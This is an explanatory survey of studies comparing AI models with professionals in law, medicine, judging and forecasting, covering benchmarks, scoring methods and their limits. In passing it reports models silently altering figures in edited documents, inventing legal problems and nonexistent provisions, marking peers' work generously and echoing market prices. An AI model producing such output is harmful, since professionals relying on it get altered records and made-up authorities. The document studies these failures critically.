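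Models are much less reliable at producing complete work. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* describes a sample task about an invented $458 million acquisition. The model must read eight contracts and related papers, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk and draft a memo. To pass, it must meet all 57 criteria, which cover nine legal issues. When the test launched, the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed 14.2% of the tasks, according to Artificial Analysis. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a similar test on 100 professional documents totalling 4,592 pages. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion 33.2% of the time.

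All-or-nothing marking makes good work look poor. The test on professional documents has about 13 criteria for each document. If a model had an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all 13 only about a third of the time (0.92¹³ ≈ 0.34). A lawyer using such a model can therefore expect a typical answer to contain most of what matters but lack something. The overall pass rate does not show how many of the failures are clauses the model did not find and how many are risks it found but misjudged.

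### When a model edits the document

Professionals also ask models to reorganise documents, which seems to need even less judgement than searching them. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on this in April 2026, using real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

To score thousands of edits without paying experts to check them, the researchers paired every edit with one that reverses it. In the accounting example, the model splits a charity's ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A model that made no mistakes would reproduce the original. A program written for each domain then compares the content of the two versions. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 grams of butter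 to 800 lowers the score sharply, while writing 0.2 kilograms does not affect it. The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits, and nobody corrected the document along the way.

After the first round trip, the three leading models scored between 94 and 97 out of 100. By the end, the documents scored 80.9 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1 with Claude 4.6 Opus and 71.5 with GPT 5.4, an average loss of 25%. The average loss across all 19 models was about half. A few large failures, round trips that lost at least ten points each, accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Someone who stops checking because the first few edits are perfect could therefore easily miss the one that ruins the ledger. The leading models also tended to alter content more than delete it, and an incorrect figure is hard to notice when it is in the column where a figure belongs.

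The 25% is a fall in a similarity score, not the share of facts in a document that were wrong. It comes from a demanding set-up, with 20 edits in a row, irrelevant files alongside the document and no human review. GPT 5.4 scored about 91 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 60 on documents of 10,000. Seventeen of the 19 models kept Python code almost intact. Newer models have since replaced those Laban and colleagues tested, and progress had been fast. A version of GPT 4o from November 2024, 16 months older than GPT 5.4, scored 14.7. The exact rates are probably out of date, but a professional who keeps the original and compares each new version with it has some protection whatever the rate is.

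Some of these edits needed more judgement than they seemed to. In a separate analysis, GPT 5.2 did worse on edits that involved classifying, splitting or merging material than on local changes to the text. Splitting a ledger by category, which an accountant might call clerical work, requires deciding whether a train ticket to a conference counts as travel or training, and two accountants could decide differently.

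### Choices inside a search or a summary

Search tools usually rank passages by how closely their text resembles the question. Magesh and colleagues point out that relevance in law also depends on which court decided a case, when, and under what conditions its rule applies. In a trial query outside their scored set, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*, a Supreme Court decision that the Court had overruled in 2022. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases, but checking only that a case exists would not have caught this error, because *Casey* is real.

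Suppose the clinics' lawyer asks whether courts enforce limits on liability for lost data. The tool finds 200 passages and gives the model the ten that rank highest. The model summarises all ten fairly, and the lawyer confirms each reference. The eleventh passage is from a recent decision in which a court in the clinics' own state refused to enforce such a limit. Checking the ten references will not reveal it. By ranking the passages, the tool has in effect judged which authorities matter, although the lawyer asked only for a search. If a legal question is new, there may be no document that settles it, and any selection then favours one way of arguing it.

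A summary involves more of these choices, because it leaves out most of the text. In *Reading Is Not Using*, a draft from August 2026, Liu and Liu measured one kind of omission. For each of the annual reports of twelve American companies, they wrote a paragraph disclosing a specific risk, such as that the company was close to breaking a covenant, a promise to its lenders to keep its debts within a certain limit. They then used a common method for long documents, in which a model takes notes on one chunk of text at a time and a decision is based on the notes alone. They used Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a small model that anyone can download.

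The researchers ran each company's text in two arrangements, for 24 runs at each length. On short texts that fitted in one chunk, the notes left out the risk in all 24 runs. On the longest texts, they left it out in 21. With complete annual reports, the notes included the facts about the risk for none of the twelve companies. The model had copied revenue, expenses and cash from the start of each chunk until its notes reached the length limit, often in mid-sentence. So a fact's position in the text and the length limit largely determined what counted as important. Liu and Liu say the result applies to their own version of the method. A stronger model with more room, or with instructions to look for risks, might well do better. The experiment also measured only whether a fact was missing, and a summary can mislead by its emphasis even when it includes every fact.

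### Facts that a model can quote but does not use

Giving the model the whole document avoids losing information in the notes, but Liu and Liu's main experiment shows that a fact in the document can still fail to affect the model's judgement. They use the term *retrieval-integration gap* for the difference between what a model can retrieve from a document and what affects its judgement.

For each company, they prepared six versions of a short text that differed in one paragraph. One version contained the risk disclosure, and each of the others had a neutral paragraph of the same length in its place. They asked the model whether to buy, hold or sell, and recorded the probability it gave to "sell". The effect of the disclosure at a given length is

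effect = probability of "sell" with the disclosure − average probability of "sell" with the five neutral paragraphs.

If the probability is 30.0% with the disclosure and averages 26.8% without it, the effect is 3.2 percentage points.

The researchers then lengthened the text from 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) to 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens (nearly 100,000 words), adding only accounting and legal prose that had nothing to do with the company. The information about the company stayed the same, so a careful analyst would give the disclosure the same weight at every length. Inserting any paragraph can shift a model's answer slightly, so the researchers also measured the effect of ten irrelevant paragraphs per company. In separate sessions, they asked the model directly what the filing said about the risk and checked its answers against a key.

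| Total length of the text, in tokens | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base: effect on "sell", in percentage points | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base: companies for which it retrieved the facts | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen3.5-27B: effect on "sell", in percentage points | 10.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| qwen3.8-max: effect on its estimated risk of default, in percentage points | 6.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

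At 32,000 tokens and above, the disclosure affected the smaller model's recommendation no more than an irrelevant paragraph did, but the model could still state the facts for all twelve companies. It never reported a disclosure that was absent, so it was not just guessing that a risk existed.

Another test used seven versions of each risk, from almost harmless to close to default. Between the mildest version and the worst, the probability of "sell" rose by 23 points in the short text but only 4 points in the longest. The model still put pairs of risks in the right order 79% of the time in the longest text, compared with 93% in the short one. An investor using it on the longest text would get advice that leaned in the right direction but treated a near default as only slightly worse than a minor settlement.

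In stronger models, the loss came at greater text lengths. The larger Qwen3.5-27B gave the disclosure about as much weight at 128,000 tokens as the smaller model had at 2,000, though this was only a third of the weight it gave in the short text. The commercial model, qwen3.8-max, kept about half of the original effect, but at full length the effect could no longer be distinguished from that of an irrelevant paragraph. With only twelve companies, the decline was not statistically clear either.

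The researchers removed one real passage from each of twenty annual reports to see whether the same thing happens with risks that companies had disclosed themselves. In short excerpts, removing the passage changed the larger Qwen model's probability of "sell" by 3.7 points on average, with a margin of error that just included zero. In the full reports, removing it did not change the probability, although the model could retrieve all twenty passages. A full report also contains other facts about the company, some of which may rightly make the passage less important, so the experiment with unrelated padding is clearer evidence.

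The paper is marked as a very preliminary draft, and most of its detail comes from one small model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. This model has not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and few people would use it for investment advice. Liu and Liu chose it because the tools they needed to inspect a model's internal workings existed only for models of this type. In longer texts, the disclosure made the version with later training less inclined to sell when the padding came first but more inclined to sell when it came last, which the researchers cannot explain. They also did not test the strongest models of late 2026, so their results don't establish how large the gap is in those models.

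### Why a restatement helps

The risk paragraph left an equally clear trace inside the smaller model in long and short texts, so the model had read it. A paragraph's content can reach this model's final answer through the attention mechanism, which can access earlier words, or through a compressed, fixed-size record of everything the model has read, which is updated with each new token.

The researchers interfered with each route in turn. When they replaced the compressed record with one made from a text without the disclosure, about 65% of the disclosure's effect disappeared. When they blocked attention to the paragraph, 44 to 48% disappeared. The two figures total more than 100% because each route feeds the other. In a record of fixed size, more text leaves less room for any one fact, which would explain why the effect fades in longer texts. The results for position fit this account. Moving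 the disclosure further from the question made no measurable difference in a text of 8,000 tokens, but padding the text to 32,000 tokens reduced the effect.

The same account explains why models can still retrieve information from long documents. A question like "What does the filing say about the debt covenant?" names what to look for, and the attention mechanism can go back to it. To answer "Buy, hold or sell?", the model has to work out for itself which of several thousand sentences should affect the answer. Deciding what is relevant to a question is a large part of evaluating it, and it is the first part to fail in a long document.

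Liu and Liu tried several remedies at 128,000 tokens. Copying the risk paragraph word for word before the final question produced an effect of 1.3 points, within the noise. Giving qwen3.8-max more time to reason did not restore the effect, and reduced it in short texts. Working from notes on each chunk left no effect at any length, because the notes omitted the risk.

The researchers succeeded when they first asked the model to report the filing's information about the particular risk, including amounts and current status. They then placed the short, structured answer directly before the investment question and kept the whole filing available. The effect rose to 8.5 points, and the results for all twelve companies moved in the expected direction. In complete annual reports, the effect rose from slightly below zero to 4.3 points. A restatement written by the researchers worked about as well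 as the model's own. They could not establish why a restatement works when an exact copy does not, because the two differed in length, wording and structure. A compact statement may be easier to carry in the compressed record.

An effect of 8.5 points is well above the 3.2 points that the disclosure had in a short text without the restatement. The experiment shows whether a fact changes the recommendation, but not how much it should. In short texts the restatement raised the effect to 12.6 points, so it may give a risk too much weight as well as bring in one that the model would have ignored. An analyst who has the model restate every risk but none of the company's strengths could get overly pessimistic advice.

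The remedy also depends on someone knowing which risk to ask about. The researchers knew because they had planted it. The clinics' lawyer had already judged that lost data matters when asking about the agreement's terms on liability for it. A lawyer who asks only "Is this a good contract?" leaves that judgement to the model. A professional can therefore separate retrieval from evaluation to a useful degree by listing the issues before the model reads the document, getting an answer on each and then weighing the answers. The list will miss any issue the professional has not thought of, so it makes sense to ask the model for others afterwards.

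Liu and Liu's method also suggests a simple check on any recommendation from the model. The lawyer can change the limit in clause 14 from twelve months' fees to one month's and ask again in a new conversation. If the model still describes the contract as acceptable in much the same terms, its advice probably did not depend on the clause. Opening the cited clause can't reveal this, because the model can quote a clause accurately without basing its advice on it.

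### One exam, two kinds of task

A Polish study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), measured extraction and judgement in the same area of law. It entered GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik-11B-v2.6, a smaller Polish model, for the 2025 exam that prospective members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, must pass. The questions were not known in advance, and the time limits were the same as for the human candidates.

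The researchers also tested how well the models could extract the facts that decide whether an appeal is admissible, such as the filing date, the fee paid and whether the other side received a copy. On 101 past cases, GPT-4.1 was 98.6% accurate on yes-or-no items and 98.1% accurate on dates, amounts and counts. It did worst at identifying whether there were clear grounds for ending the case without a full judgment, which takes some interpretation. There it scored 89.8% on a measure that combines missed and false findings.

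In the written part of the exam, the models had to decide an appeal and give legal reasons for the decision. The examining committee gave 37 points out of 100 to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude and 8 to Bielik. The pass mark was 50, and the committee would have disqualified all three for fundamental errors. None scored any points for its use of legal provisions. Claude's decision was largely correct, but its reasoning contradicted itself. GPT-4.1's draft looked professional at first glance, but on closer reading the committee found that the model had "invented a problem not present in the case".

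Comparing 98% with 37 points does not cleanly separate retrieval from evaluation, because some failures in the written part were retrieval failures, including citations of provisions that do not exist. The committee also took off marks for missing signatures and the wrong number of panel members, and each model wrote only one judgment. All three models are now old, and the contract law professors in the study that Ho and Martin describe preferred answers from newer AI to those of their colleagues. Even so, nobody could have predicted the quality of GPT-4.1's judgment from its near-perfect extraction.

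The multiple-choice part showed that two models can make very different use of the same search results. After the exam, Karp and colleagues gave each model the ten legal provisions that a search had ranked most relevant to each question. GPT-4.1's score rose from 72% to 84%, while Claude's fell from 64% to 54%. The committee thought a person with access to all the legislation would have answered everything correctly.

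The researchers also gave another model, GPT-4o, the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, and asked it to mark the written judgments. It awarded 88 points to GPT-4.1, 90 to Claude and 85 to Bielik. For the use of legal provisions, GPT-4o gave each of them 28 points out of 30, where the committee had given all three zero.

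## How AI performs where an evaluation has a right answer

GPT-4o marked the Polish judgments generously, which is a reason to score AI evaluations against a right answer rather than another opinion. Later tests often settle a diagnosis, events settle a forecast, and some legal questions have an answer that follows from a rule. In all three areas, the best models have matched or outscored professionals in published comparisons, though each comparison covers only part of the professional's work.

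### Diagnosis from written records

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues published the best-known medical comparison, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, in *Science* in April 2026. They tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, on five sets of written cases, and then tested the finished version, o1, on the records of real emergency patients.

The first set was 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series that researchers have used to test diagnostic software since the 1950s. For each case, the model wrote a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the diseases the patient might have. Two doctors scored each list from 0 to 5, giving 5 to any list that contained the exact diagnosis. One patient had a rare infection caused by the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. The model ranked anthrax first, tularaemia second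 and the correct diagnosis third, and received a 5.

The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. The journal had published many of the cases before the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the training data may have included some of the answers. The model did slightly worse on later cases, listing the correct diagnosis in 73.5% of them compared with 79.8% of earlier ones, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

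The most widely quoted result came from another set of five cases, which tested management, meaning what to do for the patient next. Two doctors marked the model's answers against a scheme that 25 experts had helped to develop, and its median score was 89%. In an earlier study of the same cases, GPT-4 had scored 42% and doctors with their usual reference sources 34%.

Results on the other sets were more mixed. When doctors marked how well each answer set out its clinical reasoning, o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for senior doctors. But it was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss. On six older, unpublished cases, it scored 97% and doctors scored 74%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

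The emergency experiment is stronger evidence, because the model and the doctors assessed the same patients and the markers did not know whose work they were reading. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) report in their preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, that they picked patients at random from two weeks of emergency admissions at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and included 76 of them in the final analysis. They took the text in each patient's record at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), after the emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care.

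Two senior doctors and o1 read the same text and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors established what each patient really had by reading the complete records, including follow-up visits, and then marked the lists. Before the marking, software reduced every list to plain disease names and spelled out abbreviations so that style would not reveal the source. When asked to guess whether a person or a model had written each list, one marker answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of them and the other for 94.4%. The table shows the share of patients for whom the list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

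| Point in the patient's care | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients and the better of the two doctors about 42. By admission, o1 was right about 62 and the better doctor about 60, while the two doctors differed from each other by seven. The researchers found significant differences only at the first two points. Both doctors specialised in internal medicine, and an emergency specialist might have done better with a triage note. Two doctors are also too few to represent the profession when doctors differ this much.

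### What the scores reward

*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter to *Science* reprinted by allenlimd, argues that the 89% score for management mostly measures how much the model wrote. One question was how to investigate a patient's unexplained weight loss. The marking scheme listed 22 items worth 19 points in total and deducted nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests. A scan of the abdomen earned one point, as did asking whether the patient could afford food. A doctor who named the five most useful tests would earn about five points, while a model that named everything would earn nearly all 19.

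The *New England Journal of Medicine* cases had a similar weakness. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. The markers rated the plan "helpful", one step below the top score. In a hospital, those tests would cost money, delay treatment and produce some false alarms.

The letter also points out that in five of the six experiments the doctors' scores came from earlier studies, so different people had marked the doctors' answers and the model's. That makes the size of the 55-point gap unreliable. Long answers probably don't account for the whole gap, because GPT-4 also tends to write at length and scored only 42% on the same cases.

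The critics are less convincing when they treat the non-significant results as signs that the model had little advantage. On the six unpublished cases, the researchers estimated that o1-preview scored 20 points higher than doctors, but the margin of error ran from slightly below zero to 41 points, so six cases were too few to distinguish a large advantage from none. The letter also says that o1 ranked the right diagnosis first for 67.1% of emergency patients, but that figure counts a right diagnosis anywhere in its list of up to five. Doctors had the same limit, so the objection about long lists is much weaker for the emergency cases, although a doctor who named only two diseases still had fewer chances of being right.

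Other critics accept the scores but question how far they extend. In a Perspective published with the paper in *Science*, and quoted by allenlimd, Ashley Hopkins and Erik Cornelisse comment that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the researcher Gustavo Carneiro objected to a press release that described the emergency results as decisions. The model had offered a second opinion on paper and had managed no patients. Wei Xing noted that nobody had analysed which patients the model got wrong. If its errors were concentrated among elderly people or those who speak little English, the 67% average would overstate how well it performs for them.

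Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. The model and the doctors worked only from text, while a doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and struggling to breathe. Clinicians had tidied up many of the written cases for teaching, which probably made them easier for the model. The researchers call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and want trials with patients. They described the model's performance as "superhuman" in the preprint but dropped the word from the published title.

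### Patients without a diagnosis yet

Some of the same researchers have since worked with patients whose diagnosis nobody knew in advance. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. One hundred adults described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE chose its own questions and suggested possible diagnoses. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons.

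Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's record. It was on AMIE's list for 90% of patients and among its first three suggestions for 75%. Evaluators who did not know the source rated diagnoses from AMIE and the clinic's own staff as similar in quality. They rated AMIE's treatment plans as equally safe, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money. That fits the complaint about long lists, since a plan that includes every reasonable test usually costs more and is harder to follow than a selective one.

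The clinicians received AMIE's transcript and list before they saw the patient, so their opinions were not independent of AMIE's. Its suggestions may have improved their diagnoses or influenced which diagnosis was recorded. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could also examine the patient. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded mental health problems and known pregnancies. The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved anyone's health.

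### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

Legal decisions rarely have a follow-up record, but an experimenter can write a case in which the law supports one outcome and see who follows the law. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested GPT-4o this way, reusing an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case. The material came from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025).

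The experiment had a *factorial design*, meaning the researchers varied two factors separately. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either agreed or conflicted with precedent. Comparing the four resulting versions of the case shows how much each factor matters while the other stays fixed.

Judges and GPT-4o each decided whether to uphold a conviction in an experiment that varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the conviction. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, but precedent did not noticeably do so. GPT-4o was strongly affected by precedent and not by sympathy. Law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several ways of wording the instructions to make the model decide more like a judge, without success.

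With 31 judges, there were only about eight per version, so the size of the effects is uncertain. Running GPT-4o hundreds of times measures its behaviour precisely, but it is still only one decision-maker.

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), has a clearer right answer. As Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes it, a driver injures a friend in an accident while giving them a lift, and the court has to decide which state's law applies. The choice can matter a great deal if, for example, only one of the states caps damages. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule might be that the law of the place of the accident always governs, while a standard might require the law of the state with the closest connection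 to the dispute, which leaves more to the judge.

GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every case, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. If a court has only two states' laws to choose from, choosing at random would be right half the time. Because the sample is small, the judges' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 65%, but even 65% is far below GPT-5's score.

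Some of the gap may come from the answer key. When the case was governed by a standard, the correct answer depended on someone's judgement of which state had the closest connection, and a judge who weighed the connections differently was not necessarily wrong. But the judges were only somewhat more likely to follow the law when a rule applied, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the vagueness of standards can't be the main reason for their low score.

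### Whether departing from the rule is a mistake

Posner and Saran argue that the judges' "apparent weakness" is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. They do not conclude that courts should replace judges with GPT-5. Cynthia Norton, an American bankruptcy judge, quotes the passage from *Judge AI*. In the University of Chicago's Ryerson Lecture on 16 April 2026, Posner added that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports the lecture.

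This argument has some merit. Legislators can't foresee every case, and a judge who enforces a rule when doing so defeats the rule's purpose has judged badly. A test that counts every departure from the rule as an error would penalise the decisions for which people value experienced judges.

But the experiments give the argument only limited support. If judges depart from rules to avoid injustice, they should do so mainly where the rule works badly, and they should mostly agree on which cases those are. In the accident case, judges gave inconsistent results and, as Posner said in the lecture, sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. A judge who misreads where the accident happened is not exercising discretion. And if half the judges apply one state's law and half the other's, an injured passenger's compensation may depend on which judge hears the case, which is the kind of variation that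 *Noise* objects to.

The judges in the war-crimes case responded consistently to how sympathetic the defendant was. Whether that is a strength depends on why sympathy matters. A defendant's remorse might properly affect a sentence. It is harder to see why a likeable defendant should have a better chance of overturning a conviction on a point of law, and few judges would give likeability as a reason in a written opinion.

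The comparison with students is weaker still. Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than professionals because it decided like students, who are worse judges than professionals. But students may be worse at running a trial, assessing witnesses or writing an opinion and still be better at ignoring a defendant's charm, the only one of these skills the experiment measured.

Neither experiment separates cases in which following the rule is plainly unjust from cases in which it is merely unwelcome to one side. A proper test of the argument would mix the two and see who can tell them apart. A good judge would depart from the rule only in the unjust cases. A model that never departed from it would get those cases wrong, while a judge swayed by sympathy would also depart from it when the result was merely unwelcome.

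Until someone runs such a test, the results suggest dividing the work. A judge could ask a model what the rule requires, then decide whether there is good reason to depart from it. The judge would at least be departing from the rule deliberately and could explain why. In the lecture, Posner gave other reasons for keeping human judges. For cases that could go either way, he would rather have a human "flip the coin", because people can then argue about the decision. Posner also said that courts belong to a hierarchy and respond to political and social pressure, and that a model's stated reasons, like a judge's, may not be what decided the case.

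### Forecasting

Nobody has to write an answer key for a forecast, because events supply one. A single forecast is still hard to judge. If an analyst gives a merger a 70% chance of approval and the regulator blocks it, the analyst may have been unlucky. Over many questions, a score can separate luck from skill. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average of

(probability given − outcome)²,

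where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The 70% forecast costs 0.09 if the merger goes through and 0.49 if it doesn't, and the lowest average wins. Answers that lie in the future also can't be in a model's training data.

The usual human standard is the *superforecaster*, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two types of question. Dataset questions concern regularly updated figures such as share prices or interest rates. Market questions come from websites where people bet on or predict events. In the first comparison, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model. As recently as April 2026, superforecasters led the highest-scoring AI system on market questions by 80.3 points to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench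 Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

By July, that lead had gone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them.

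Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on later questions, and it agrees that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

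Good Judgment's other main objection is that the systems may be copying. On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, and in earlier results GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Repeating the price is closer to retrieval than to evaluation, because other people made the judgement. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the scores as of 11 August and found that, of the forecasters with enough settled questions to test, 442 had done worse than the price they were given and none had clearly beaten it. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median. The objection therefore counts against the human benchmark too, since on these questions the superforecasters added little to what a client could have read from the market price.

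Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of an old benchmark by having professionals and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reported the latest results on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

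The result doesn't prove that the two teams are equal, because scores vary so much between questions that a modest real difference could go unnoticed. Professionals took the top four individual places. The choice of system also matters a great deal. A team of all 274 AI entrants trailed the professionals by 12 points. An analyst who relies on an ordinary AI forecaster because the best ones match experts may get much worse forecasts than expected.

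Some forecasters have changed their minds as results have come in. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks they are close, and he noted in August that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition. He works with a company that builds such systems. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting models.

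### Who gathers the facts and chooses the question

Except with AMIE's patients and in the forecasts, the models in these tests worked from material that someone else had prepared. The war-crimes judges received a file that included the relevant precedents. In the emergency experiment, the later records included the treating doctors' assessments, so o1 and the two doctors were partly judging colleagues' conclusions. A good score on such a case shows that the model can weigh the facts it is given, but not that it would have asked for them.

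*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability in November on 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain, using records from a public database built at the same Boston hospital. The AI agent starts with the patient's account of the illness and must work through the examinations before it gives a diagnosis. The best agent was right about half the time. This score is not directly comparable with the one in the *Science* study, which used different patients and marking, but the task is closer to what an emergency doctor does.

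An earlier study, described in Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), tested 21 models on each stage of a patient's care and found them much better at reaching the final diagnosis than at the open-ended reasoning that comes first. Similarly, o1 scored lower at triage than at later stages. It missed a third of the diagnoses at triage, even though it outscored the two doctors there by a large margin.

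An overall score also treats every mistake alike. Suppose ten of 100 patients with chest pain have a condition that will kill them without quick treatment. A system that declares all 100 safe is right 90% of the time but misses all ten of those patients. Wu and colleagues therefore counted urgent diagnoses separately, and every model missed between 24% and 45% of them. A hospital deciding whether to use such a system needs that figure more than the overall score.

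In most of these tests, someone else also chose the question, and real decisions often depend on a different one. Alexander notes that it is still unclear how well AI forecasters handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Professionals often ask such questions. The clinics' lawyer wants to know what the host will do if the clinics demand a higher limit on liability, and what it will do if they don't. Only one of those conditions will be met, so the forecast for the other can never be scored.

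Brodeur and colleagues make a similar point about emergency medicine, where the pressing decisions are often how urgently to treat a patient and where to send them, rather than the exact diagnosis. The hospital had admitted every patient in their experiment, so the experiment could not test whether o1 could recognise patients who could safely go home.

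## How AI performs where experts disagree

No later event shows how good a grant proposal was, as one does for a forecast, so researchers test AI on this kind of evaluation by comparing its judgements with those of qualified people. Because qualified people often disagree too, researchers also need to measure *expert agreement*, which is how often these people independently reach the same evaluation, corrected for chance where possible.

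### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 grant proposals, and each chooses 20 to fund. They give the same verdict on 80, which sounds like a strong consensus. However, both reject most proposals, so they would often agree even if they drew lots. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If each reviewer independently chose 20% of proposals at random, they would both fund a given proposal with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both reject it with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The 80 shared verdicts consist of 70 rejections and 10 awards, so each reviewer would turn down half of the proposals the other wants to fund.

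Suppose an AI also picks 20 proposals and has a kappa of 0.375 with each reviewer. It agrees with them as well as they agree with each other, so a funder could replace either reviewer with the AI without making the panel less consistent. But the AI would still reject half of each reviewer's choices, and nobody would know whether its choices were better or worse. Raw agreement can make an AI look even better, because an AI that rejected every proposal would agree with each reviewer on 80 out of 100 despite having a kappa of zero.

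What a low kappa means depends on why the expert reviewers disagree. If they share a standard but make random errors in applying it, a rater that applied it without error would agree with each reviewer more than the reviewers agree with each other. For example, if two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.36, the error-free rater's scores would correlate at 0.6 (the square root of 0.36) with each of theirs. But if one reviewer values rigour and the other originality, there is no shared standard for an AI to match, and a score between theirs is only a compromise.

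### Clear questions and vague ones

Models tend to agree with experts on the questions where experts agree with each other. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another tries to help. Three experts rated the helpers' replies on 21 questions, such as whether a reply offered practical advice or showed an understanding of the other person's experience. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same questions. The three models gave similar ratings, so the researchers used Gemini for the detailed comparison.

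The ratings were on scales, so the researchers used a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A gap of four points therefore counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. The median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini. The researchers compared Gemini with the median of the three experts' ratings, which contains less random error than any one expert's rating, so the higher figure doesn't show that Gemini was the better judge.

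The range across questions matters more than those medians. The experts' kappa was 0.77 on practical advice, which is easy to spot in a text, but 0.29 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings. Across all 21 questions, it ran from 0.11 to 0.84. Gemini's agreement with the experts ran from 0.17 to 0.86 and was mostly high and low on the same questions. A manager who wants a model to rate customer calls could therefore start by having three experienced colleagues rate a sample independently. If they disagree, the manager probably needs a clearer question more than a better model. But a clearer question can also leave out what matters, such as whether the other person felt understood, which is harder to agree on than how many questions a helper asked.

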